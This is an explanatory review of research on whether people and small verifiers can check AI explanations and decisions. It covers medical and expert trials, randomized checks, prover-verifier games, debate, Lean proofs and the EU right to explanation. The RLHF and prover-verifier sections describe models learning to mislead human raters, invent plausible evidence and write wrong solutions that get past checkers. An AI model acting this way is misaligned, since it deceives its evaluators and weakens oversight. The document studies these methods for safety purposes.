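The measures would help a loan officer most with the parts of the case she can check. If the system links each default it mentions to the entry in the credit file, she can check in seconds whether the default belongs to the applicant. An experienced officer could also make her own decision before seeing the score, which would give her something to compare it with. A new officer who can't yet estimate the risk of default would only be comparing the score with a guess.

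## Do experts check explanations better than non-experts?

Experts can compare an explanation with what they already know about the subject, so they should catch more bad explanations than non-experts.

It is hard to test whether experts check explanations better than non-experts, because an expert who already knows the answer can reject wrong advice without using the explanation. To find out whether she used it, researchers have to vary the quality of the explanation separately from the quality of the advice, and only some experiments do this.

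### Doctors reading chest X-rays

In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues showed 85 doctors and medical students 80 chest X-rays each. All the participants had training in reading such images but were not specialist radiologists, so they fall somewhere between experts and non-experts. For each image, a model suggested a finding, such as pneumonia, and its suggestions were right 70% of the time. Participants said whether the finding was definitely present, maybe present or not present. They saw 20 images with the suggestion alone, 20 with a saliency map (a heat map of the regions that most influenced the model), 20 with a written explanation, and 20 with both.

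Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was factually correct, regardless of whether the suggestion was right. For example, an explanation could accurately describe a shadow on the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease.

Accuracy across all the images was about the same in the four conditions. But when the model's suggestion was wrong, people with a written explanation were right 6.2 percentage points less often than people with a saliency map, and 7.3 points less often than people with both. People did worst when a wrong suggestion came with a mostly accurate written explanation. They were then about 10 points more likely to agree with the model than with no explanation.

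Kayser and colleagues suggest that written explanations sound assertive and human, which may lead people to trust them too much. The participants' knowledge may also have led them to trust the diagnosis too much, because someone who checks a description against the X-ray and finds it accurate has a reason to believe the diagnosis, even if the description would fit several diseases.

Participants liked the written explanations best and ranked the saliency maps below having no explanation. They also thought the model with saliency maps was 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, although both used the same classifier.

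### Explanations of a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger trial that tested whether explanations would alert clinicians to a model's systematic errors. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, of whom 226 saw the model's predictions with explanations and 231 without. They read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

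The clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 points when they used an ordinary model with image-based explanations. It fell by 11.3 points with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, and the explanations did not make up for the harm. Each group had over 200 clinicians, so this failure is less likely to be the result of a small sample than most in this field.

Explanations of this kind may add little even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without the model, 87.7% with its prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the prediction. The last gain was not statistically significant.

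An explanation can also hide what an expert would object to. In 2020, Lakkaraju and Bastani studied this with people who had domain knowledge, using a model for bail decisions. Their explanations closely reproduced the model's outputs but left out its use of race and gender, and could lead people to trust a model they would otherwise have rejected. Someone who knows the law can say that race is an unacceptable reason for refusing bail, but can't tell that the model uses race if the explanation mentions only prior arrests.

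### Radiologists using a language model

More recent trials have tested explanations written by language models. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The other groups saw advice from GPT-4, an old model by then, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step chain of thought leading to one diagnosis.

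Radiologists who saw the chain of thought were right 12.2 points more often than the control group and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's mistakes. Their figures for how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched the model's give only partial support for this:

| What radiologists saw | Matched a right diagnosis with a correct explanation | Matched a right diagnosis with a wrong explanation | Matched a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
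|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Chain of thought | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

People shown the chain of thought avoided wrong diagnoses much more often than those shown the list of five, but no more often than those shown a bare diagnosis. GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote a chain of thought (80% of cases, against 75% for the bare diagnosis), so radiologists in that group received better advice. A regression that adjusted for this still favoured the chain of thought. But on the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, radiologists with the chain of thought were right 94.0% of the time, compared with 89.6% for the bare diagnosis and 95.8% for the list, and the chain of thought's advantage was no longer significant.

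Each group had only 23 to 30 radiologists. The model was usually right on the 20 cases, so the figures for wrong diagnoses come from very few cases, and those cases differed between formats. The experiment is reasonable evidence that the format matters, but weak evidence about why.

The results were less encouraging in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, where physicians made a diagnosis, could revise it after seeing a language model's answer, and could revise it again after seeing its chain of thought. When the model's answer was biased, their diagnoses often stayed the same or got worse, and the chain of thought did not reduce this effect. The size of the effect is very uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from about 7 to nearly 7,000.

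### Experts and non-experts on the same task

None of these trials included people without medical training, so they can't show whether experts do better than non-experts. Three other studies gave the same task to both groups:

- Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, had journalists and crowdworkers judge eight news items.
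- Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, had tutors and laypeople decide whether a tutor had praised a student effectively.
- Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, had people identify birds in photographs.

The bird figures below are for people who saw written explanations. The tutoring figures are for people who saw the AI's verdict with highlighted words and written reasons.

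| Task | Experts | Non-experts | How the study defined an expert | AI accuracy | Experts with AI | Non-experts with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 27 | 406 | Works as a journalist | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Praise | 47 | 48 | Trained as a tutor | 80% | 73% | 77% |
| Birds | 83 | 53 | Score on an identification test | 50% | 57% | 46% |

The journalists were right 88% of the time before they saw the AI system's rating and 89% afterwards, so they hardly needed it. They were also less likely than the crowdworkers to follow its two wrong ratings, but this may be because they recognised the false stories, not because of their expertise. Schmitt and colleagues split the journalists into groups of eight, nine and ten, which saw no explanation, highlighted passages or a written explanation. With two wrong ratings per person, each group made at most 20 judgments on wrong ratings, far too few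 to compare how well the explanations helped them catch errors. People, rather than an AI system, wrote the explanations and highlighted the passages, and the written explanations represent what an ideal system might produce.

The tutoring study had more experts, but their expertise was limited. The tutors were 22 years old on average, and without AI they were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 71.4% for laypeople who had just completed the same short training module. The tutors' training did make them more sceptical of the AI. When participants saw only the AI's verdict, tutors accepted 66.0% of the wrong verdicts and laypeople accepted 75.5%. But tutors also rejected more of the correct verdicts, 20.6% compared with 13.4%.

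Whether such scepticism pays off depends on how good the AI is. If p is the share of its verdicts that are right, u the share of right verdicts a person rejects, and o the share of wrong verdicts she accepts, then on a yes-or-no question her accuracy is

p × (1 − u) + (1 − p) × (1 − o)

With p at 0.8, as in the experiment, this gives 70.3% for the tutors and 74.2% for the laypeople. If the AI had been right only half the time and neither group had changed its behavior, the tutors would have scored slightly higher, with 56.7% against 55.6%. The two groups would have tied if the AI had been right about 57% of the time.

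When Chen and colleagues added written reasons to the verdict, tutors accepted 75.0% of the wrong verdicts instead of 66.0%, and no longer differed significantly from the laypeople. If the tutors' training had helped them spot bad reasons, they should have accepted fewer wrong verdicts when they could read the reasons.

The bird study is the best of the three for this question. It measured expertise with a test, on which experts averaged 84% and non-experts 39%, and it varied the correctness of the advice and of the explanation separately. Each person identified 12 birds and could change each answer after seeing the AI system's suggestion and explanation. The explanation was either a written description or three photographs of supposedly similar birds. The researchers counted an explanation as correct if it fitted the species the system suggested, even when the suggestion was wrong.

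Experts were more likely than non-experts to keep a right answer when the system contradicted it. They kept it 57% of the time when the explanation gave them a reason for doubt, by showing photographs that did not fit the suggested species, but only 29% of the time when all three photographs showed that species. This resembles the X-ray result, where accurate explanations made wrong advice more persuasive.

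The pattern did not appear with written descriptions. Experts kept their right answers slightly more often when the description fitted the wrong suggestion. Each person saw only three birds for each combination of advice and explanation, so small differences like this one mean little. The study also favoured people who trust their own judgment, because the researchers chose images so that the system was wrong half the time. The system had correctly identified 86% of the images they chose from.

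### Right advice with a wrong explanation

Careful checking can lead people to reject correct advice. A credit officer who overturns a correct refusal because the stated reason is false has made an error by the usual measures, even though she did what a careful reader should do.

In the bird study, both experts and non-experts were less willing to adopt a right suggestion when the photographs didn't fit it. Non-experts who had started with a wrong answer switched to the right suggestion 26 points less often with unsuitable photographs than with suitable ones. With written descriptions, the difference was only three points. The photographs may have been easier to check because, in 90% of the cases with right advice and unsuitable photographs, the three birds were not of the same species, which a beginner can often see. To notice that a description wrongly gives a cuckoo a black wing, a beginner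 would have to look closely at the picture or know the species.

Doctors also seem to overlook faults in text more readily than faults in images. When the suggestion about an X-ray was right but the explanation was poor, people with a written explanation were right 6.6 percentage points more often than people with a saliency map. They probably weren't better at checking, since they also agreed with more of the wrong suggestions. The radiologists who saw a right diagnosis with a faulty chain of thought gave the same diagnosis 94.0% of the time. Some may have missed the fault, and others may have reached the diagnosis on their own and ignored the reasoning. In an earlier experiment by Morrison and colleagues, cited by Chen and colleagues, most people who saw a flawed explanation for a right answer tried to reconcile the two instead of doubting the answer.

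An expert who catches a false reason might trust the system less on the next case, even if its advice there is sound, but these experiments were not designed to test this. Kayser and colleagues told participants that each of the four conditions used a different AI model, so that opinions of one would not affect the next. In the bird study, nobody learned during the task whether the advice had been right. Spitzer and colleagues cite work by Papenmeier and colleagues in which incorrect explanations affected people's trust in a system that was about 75% accurate, but that work does not show how a doctor would treat a system after a month of right diagnoses with bad reasons.

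### Knowledge of the subject, knowledge of AI, and time

Knowledge of the subject explains the clearest part of the difference. It helped the bird experts keep right answers, and experience has a similar effect in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced readers all rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, they rated 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5% correctly, respectively. The experiment tested resistance to a suggestion, not the ability to find faults in an explanation, so much of the most experienced readers' advantage may come from having an answer of their own.

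There is much less evidence about whether knowledge of AI helps. Two trials in Pakistan studied physicians who had been trained in it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared the effects of erroneous and error-free advice, and *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* enrolled 60 physicians. Since all the participants had the training, neither trial can show how much it helped. Among the US radiologists, the chain of thought tended to help people with basic and advanced computer skills alike, but someone can be good with computers without knowing how a language model makes mistakes.

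Time doesn't seem to explain the differences between experts and non-experts, though it may limit both. Tutors and laypeople spent about the same time on each judgment, roughly six or seven seconds with the AI's verdict alone and ten to twelve with written reasons. The doctors and students reading X-rays took 36.0 seconds without an explanation and 43.1 seconds with both text and a saliency map. The radiologists had no time limit, and they still did 4.6 points better with the chain of thought than without AI after the researchers adjusted for decision time and text length. None of these experiments compared experts with and without time pressure, so they can't show how well a doctor or credit officer would check explanations on a busy day.

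## Can a system be made to give justifications that a weaker checker can verify?

A busy doctor or credit officer needs a justification that takes much less work to check than the decision took to make. Some problems already allow this. For example, when a program highlights a path through a maze, a person can check the path by following it. Researchers are trying to get AI systems to produce such justifications, so that a person or a smaller model can check work they could not have done themselves.

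### Checking a product without working it out

A matrix is a table of numbers, and neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices. Suppose a company claims that matrix C is the product of A and B, and each has n rows and n columns. The method taught in schools needs about n³ multiplications to work out AB, which is a billion if n is 1,000. A test named after the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds needs far fewer:

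1. The checker writes a column of n numbers, r, tossing a coin to make each one 0 or 1.
2. She multiplies B by r, and then multiplies A by the result.
3. She multiplies C by r.
4. If the two final columns differ, she rejects C.

Multiplying a matrix by a single column takes about n² multiplications. The test does this three times, so it needs about three million multiplications instead of a billion. A correct C always passes, because A(Br) equals (AB)r.

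A wrong C sometimes passes too. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the company's C has 51 in place of 50. The coin tosses can produce four columns, all equally likely:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
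| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error caught |

The test catches a wrong product of any size at least half the time. A wrong entry in C is multiplied by one of the numbers in r. Switching that number between 0 and 1 changes the gap between the two final columns, whatever the rest of r contains, so the gap can be zero for at most one of the two choices. If the checker repeats the test 20 times with new coin tosses, a wrong product has at most a (1/2)²⁰ chance of passing every time, which is less than one in a million.

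The test justifies C without explaining how the company calculated it. But it works only if the company doesn't know r in advance. If the company knew that the checker would use (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column of C. The same problem arises when developers train a model against a checker, because the model gets thousands of attempts to find what the checker overlooks.

### Interactive proofs

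In the 1980s, computer scientists developed a general theory of such tests. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a claim is true, and the verifier asks questions that the prover can't predict. A good protocol meets two conditions:

- **Completeness.** If the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier.
- **Soundness.** If the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier, except with a very small probability.

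In a standard illustration, a woman who can't tell red from green wants to know whether two otherwise identical pens differ in colour. She shows them to a friend who can, puts them behind her back, and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. Then she shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, he can answer correctly every time. If they don't, he can only guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. So 20 correct answers give her very good evidence that the colours differ, even though she can't see the difference.

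These guarantees apply only to claims that have an exact meaning. "The lender was right to refuse this applicant" doesn't have one, and neither do most arguments in ordinary language. AI researchers have therefore tried to train models to meet the two conditions approximately.

### Training a model to win approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training language models to satisfy people, does not aim at soundness. People rate a model's outputs, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If the raters regularly miss some kind of error, training does not discourage it, and may reward the model for making its other errors equally hard to see.

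*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect with two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program to judge outputs from before and after the training. The readers had three minutes for each answer, and the students had ten minutes for each program.

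| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model made for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved more outputs after training, although the share of correct outputs barely rose. Carelessness does not explain the extra approvals, because the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But these programs were harder to read, and the wrong ones often passed all the tests the students wrote. On the reading task, the trained model gave more consistent arguments for its wrong answers and invented more believable evidence.

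Wen and colleagues had noticed that people usually checked a program with a few simple tests, so in training they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This is much like using the same r every time. When they rewarded correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the earlier paper's evidence. They inspected the code and found that it cut the texts so short that the model could not have worked out the answer to about 86–88% of the questions. The reward models never saw the texts. A model in that position could learn only to give answers that sound right. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

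Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the whole text and using a newer language model that could read it. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original set-up it had stayed at about 50%. The newer model may account for part of the change. When they kept that model but cut the texts again, it learned little, but it didn't trade accuracy for a higher reward as the original model had.

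The critics did not repeat the experiment with human judges or retrain the models for the other two settings, so Wen and colleagues' data still show that people accepted more wrong outputs from these particular models after training. But the criticism makes it doubtful that ordinary RLHF has an effect this large. Wen and colleagues told the critics that they deliberately limited the information because human raters often lack information too, but they don't mention this in their paper. The critics accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead.

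In the flawed set-up, the reward model can't see the text, so it can judge an argument only by how it sounds. An officer who approves a refusal without opening the credit file is in the same position.

### Training a model against a small verifier

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, changed the training so that it would reward both correctness and ease of checking. They worked at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family and with school arithmetic problems whose answers they knew. The method builds on an earlier proposal by Anil and colleagues (2021), and has four steps:

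1. A small model, the verifier, learns to score solutions. It sees correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem and learns to give the correct ones higher scores.
2. A much larger model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles, which it receives as an instruction. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the deceptive role, which the paper calls "sneaky", it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
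3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions, including the deceptive ones, to the verifier's training examples.
4. They return both models to their starting state and repeat the process with the new examples.

In the first step, the verifier gives each solution z a score V(z). The scores imply a probability that the first of two solutions is the correct one,

P(z₁ is correct) = σ(V(z₁) − V(z₂))

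where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training raises this probability for pairs in which z₁ really is correct.

The prover's reward also depends on how its solution compares with others that it wrote for the same problem in the same role. A solution that scores above their average gains the difference if it fits the role and loses that amount if it doesn't. Any other solution loses 1. A simpler reward, which gave each solution that fitted the role its score from the verifier, worked less well. The researchers suspect that the helpful and deceptive solutions drifted into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the arithmetic.

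The deceptive role separates this method from RLHF. In that role, the prover writes wrong solutions designed to get past the verifier, and the verifier learns to catch them in the next round. Over several rounds, the prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that the verifier would accept.

The verifier was a stand-in for people, so Kirchner and colleagues also asked human contractors to judge solutions within 45 seconds. They first tried solutions from a model trained only to get the right answer. That model became very accurate, but it wrote increasingly long solutions that worked out each problem in several ways, and late in training its text was largely unintelligible. The contractors became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions. When they judged the helpful prover's solutions instead, the contractors became faster and more accurate from round to round.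 By the end, they could judge these solutions about as well as those of the original model, which had got far fewer problems right.

This transfer from a small model to people is the paper's most important result, because nothing in the training required the prover to write for human readers. Contractors also found deceptive solutions harder to judge as training went on, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Both provers are the same model with different instructions, so a company that released the helpful one would also be releasing the deceptive one, unless it first trained the model not to take on the deceptive role.

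Kirchner and colleagues call the method's loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only on correctness. The method's success also depended on the relative size of the two models. It worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, perhaps because a prover can predict the mistakes of a model so similar to itself.

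The largest obstacle to using the method elsewhere is that training requires known correct answers. A lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so it would have to hope that a model trained on arithmetic would also give checkable justifications for credit decisions. Kirchner and colleagues trained on a single set of problems and did not test whether this happens.

### Separating the solution from the write-up

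The loss in accuracy from training a model to write checkable solutions may arise because the model also uses that text to work out the answer, and writing it for a weak reader may interfere with this. Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution so that it is readable.

Kim and Lee (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver only to be correct and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrote the solver's solution for a small verifier. As before, a deceptive version of the translator received the true answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one.

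The solver was right on 57.0% of the test problems and the translator's versions on 56.9%, so the rewriting barely reduced accuracy. A single prover trained in the ordinary way was right on only 22.3%. That gap is far larger than the one Kirchner and colleagues found, which suggests that the comparison put the ordinary method at an unusual disadvantage. Kim and Lee point out that their single prover could not reason before writing its solution, and that this may explain much of the gap.

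The paper calls the translator "faithful" when it gives the same answer as the solver, which it did 99.8% of the time. This is much weaker than Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, because the translator can reach the solver's answer by a completely different argument.

When the solver is wrong, as it was on 43% of the problems, the translator still has to write up the wrong answer. Kim and Lee prove that if training reaches its ideal end point, the verifier rejects all these write-ups and accepts all the correct ones, though real training only approaches that point. They used a translator with 7 billion parameters and a verifier with 1.5 billion. Their results show that separating the solver from the translator can preserve accuracy, but they did not test whether people find the write-ups easier to check. Zhu and colleagues' score for how well a justification exposes errors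 would be one way to test this.

### Two models arguing before a judge

In the methods above, the checker hears from one side at a time. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two equally capable models argue for different answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. Training would reward the winner. The proposal assumes that defending a lie is harder than refuting one.

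If this works, the judge doesn't have to check the whole case. Suppose one model argues that the lender should refuse the applicant because she has two defaults, and the other replies that one of them belongs to someone else with the same name. The officer can settle that point by opening one entry in the credit file. An opponent can also point out omissions, the kind of fault that readers most often missed in the experiment by Park and colleagues. But a dishonest debater could make an argument so long and complicated that its opponent can't find the flaw in the time available. Theorists have proposed more elaborate protocols to deal with this.

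Early experiments with debate had mixed results, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer questions about a text. In 2023, Michael and colleagues let debaters read a story that was hidden from the judge. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, the usual comparison, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues used a similar setup with language models as the debaters. Debate helped both weaker models and people judge, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy.

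Experiments that hide the story from the judge may make debate look better than it is. The debaters supported their claims mainly with quotations that software had matched to the story, so the judge could rely on the quotations even if she trusted neither debater. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when judges had the same information as the debaters, they did not consistently do better with a debate than when they answered alone.

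### Recent experiments with human judges

Researchers have more recently tested whether debate can change the minds of people who start with a false belief. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Among people with mainstream views, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate, but fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after a session with a single adviser. The benefits were smaller for the sceptics, although debate made them less overconfident.

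Carro and colleagues chose topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They recruited 507 people across five experiments and arranged for about half to begin with the wrong general belief. Each participant chose between two statements, one true and one false. In the main comparison, participants then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy that argued for one of the statements, and then chose again.

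| What people saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Scores improved by a statistically significant amount with debate and did not improve with the single adviser. This is encouraging, but people who had read a debate still did only slightly better than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. The percentages imply about 90 people in the debate group and 80 in the other, so the nine-point difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance.

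Taking a confidence-weighted vote among people who had read the same debate raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss a debate afterwards did not improve accuracy. Judges who put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges, though only about a quarter of judgments were that confident. A lender could use confidence ratings to decide which cases need a second look.

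Language models were less reliable judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These results matter for training because it requires so many verdicts that developers would mostly have to use models as judges. However, some of the models could already answer most of the questions correctly, which left little room for debate to improve their accuracy.

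### Does the judge reward truth or persuasion?

A debate always produces a winner, but the judge may choose the better speaker instead of the better answer. If so, training debaters to win will teach them to speak well, and debate will have the same weakness as RLHF.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured how far style alone can move a verdict. They used detective stories with known solutions. One model accused the culprit, the other accused an innocent suspect, and 369 people who had not read the story each judged one debate. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten the arguments of one side, either the right one or the wrong one. The rewritten side used more words, more jargon or fallacious reasoning, or tried to fix an idea in the judge's mind early on.

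On average, people were 8.6 percentage points more likely to choose a side when it used one of these devices (95% confidence interval: 2.9 to 14.2 points). The four devices had similar effects, from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but too few people saw each one to establish any of the effects separately. The average probably overstates the effect of a typical rhetorical device, because the researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six language models and pushed none of them the other way.

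This result may be consistent with Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, because they made both debaters more persuasive, while Liu and colleagues gave the advantage to one side. If both sides learn the same tricks, the effects may partly cancel out, and the debater defending the truth may still have an advantage. But this isn't guaranteed, since some tricks may work better for false claims.

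Other evidence suggests that truth has the smallest advantage with the people who most need help. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) studied conversations in which a language model tried to change someone's mind. When people had little confidence in their own answer, the models were equally persuasive with true and false claims. The models had less success with a falsehood when the person was already confident of the truth. A new loan officer who is unsure about a case is like the people with little confidence. But these conversations had no opponent to expose the falsehood, so they are closer to the single adviser than to a debate.

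An opponent's objection also helps the judge only if she can tell that it is right. She can tell when it points to something she can check, such as an entry in a credit file or a sentence in a story. When the two models disagree about how much weight a default deserves, she has nothing to look up, so the style of their arguments can influence her more.

### Proofs that a program checks

In mathematics, people can replace the judge with a program that ignores style. Lean is a proof assistant, software for writing mathematics in an unambiguous formal language. The user writes a statement and then a proof. Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps, and a small core program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof.

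The reader needs to trust only the kernel, which is small enough for experts to examine closely, and the formal statement, including its definitions and assumptions. She doesn't have to understand the proof or trust whoever wrote it, so a checked proof by an unreliable language model is as good as one by a famous mathematician. Unlike Freivalds' test, the check doesn't depend on chance.

Proofs that a computer can check solve a practical problem in research mathematics. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research-level problems set by specialists. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company wrote that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. In August, it announced that its model Astra had solved ten problems that had each been open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI published Lean proofs of all ten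 alongside a 249-page manuscript, and that the proofs contained no uses of "sorry", the word Lean users write in place of a step they haven't proved yet. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that the model produced the mathematical arguments, and that people at the company helped put them into Lean and take responsibility for their correctness.

In October 2026, OpenAI released *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* along with 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of which include Lean proofs. A specialist who needed a week to check each manuscript would take almost 14 years to check them all. Lean's kernel can check the formal proofs without a specialist. For the other manuscripts, readers have to judge an argument in ordinary language, and The Next Web reports that OpenAI says those results could contain errors.

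Even with a Lean proof, somebody has to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. The twin prime conjecture makes a good example. It says that there is no end to the pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. In symbols, it says that for every number N there is a prime p such that

p > N and p + 2 is prime

Suppose a model wrote this instead:

if p > N, then p + 2 is prime

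The two lines look alike, but the second is trivial to prove. The model can choose p = 3 for every N, because 3 and 3 + 2 = 5 are both prime. The kernel would correctly accept this proof, but the statement it proves is not the twin prime conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to prove for well over a century.

A careful reader with some training in logic could catch that mistake. Catching others requires knowledge of Lean. For example, with Lean's whole numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0 because negative numbers aren't available, and dividing by zero gives 0 instead of an error. A formula copied from a textbook may therefore mean something different in Lean. Assumptions may also contradict each other, in which case anyone can prove anything from them.

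Research results are harder still, because their statements depend on long chains of definitions. One of the October manuscripts contains a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, for a family of objects called CM abelian varieties. To check a formal statement of that result, a reader would have to know what mathematicians mean by each of these terms and confirm that every definition in the chain matches that meaning. Only a specialist who knows Lean, or works with someone who does, can do that. But she has to read only the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. She would also have to judge whether the result is new or important, because the kernel can't.

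Part of the loan decision could have a proof of this kind. A lender could state formally that its software refuses every applicant whose score is above the threshold and approves everyone else, and a proof assistant could check a proof that the program does exactly that. The applicant wouldn't need to trust the programmers. But the proof would treat the threshold and the facts in her file as given, so it would still hold if one of the defaults listed there belonged to someone else.

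## Does a legal right to an explanation let people challenge a decision?

A lender may have logs, attributions and even proofs about its software, but it has little reason to show them to an applicant it has refused unless the law requires it to. EU law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, and US law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. These rules help an applicant challenge a refusal if she can use the explanation to find something wrong with the decision and persuade somebody to change it.

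### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian woman, called CK in court papers, wanted a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. The operator turned her down because a credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had used an automated assessment to judge that she was not creditworthy enough. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK this information. The agency went to court, arguing that the information it had not already given her was a trade secret.

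According to the full judgment, available from the free legal database BAILII, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found in October 2019 that the agency had broken the GDPR. The agency had told CK that it gave equal weight to certain socio-demographic facts about her, which didn't explain how it had arrived at her score. The score it disclosed also suggested that her credit was very good, although the operator had refused her. But the City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the court's decision, thought the agency had already told her enough.

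CK challenged the council in another court, which asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert named CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that would have received the same value. The expert said the agency should also list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify this information.

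The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the GDPR required. The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that people have a genuine right to an explanation, and that its main purpose is to let them express their view of a decision and contest it. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation has to cover the method "actually applied", and the person should be able to tell from it what the company did with her data.

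The CJEU held that a company can't meet this standard by handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that a company could tell the person how much a change in her data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017.

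The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful to how the decision was made, and the Court also wanted an explanation that a layperson can follow. A formula is faithful, but a layperson can't follow it. A short list of reasons can easily be clear but unfaithful, and the person who receives it usually can't tell.

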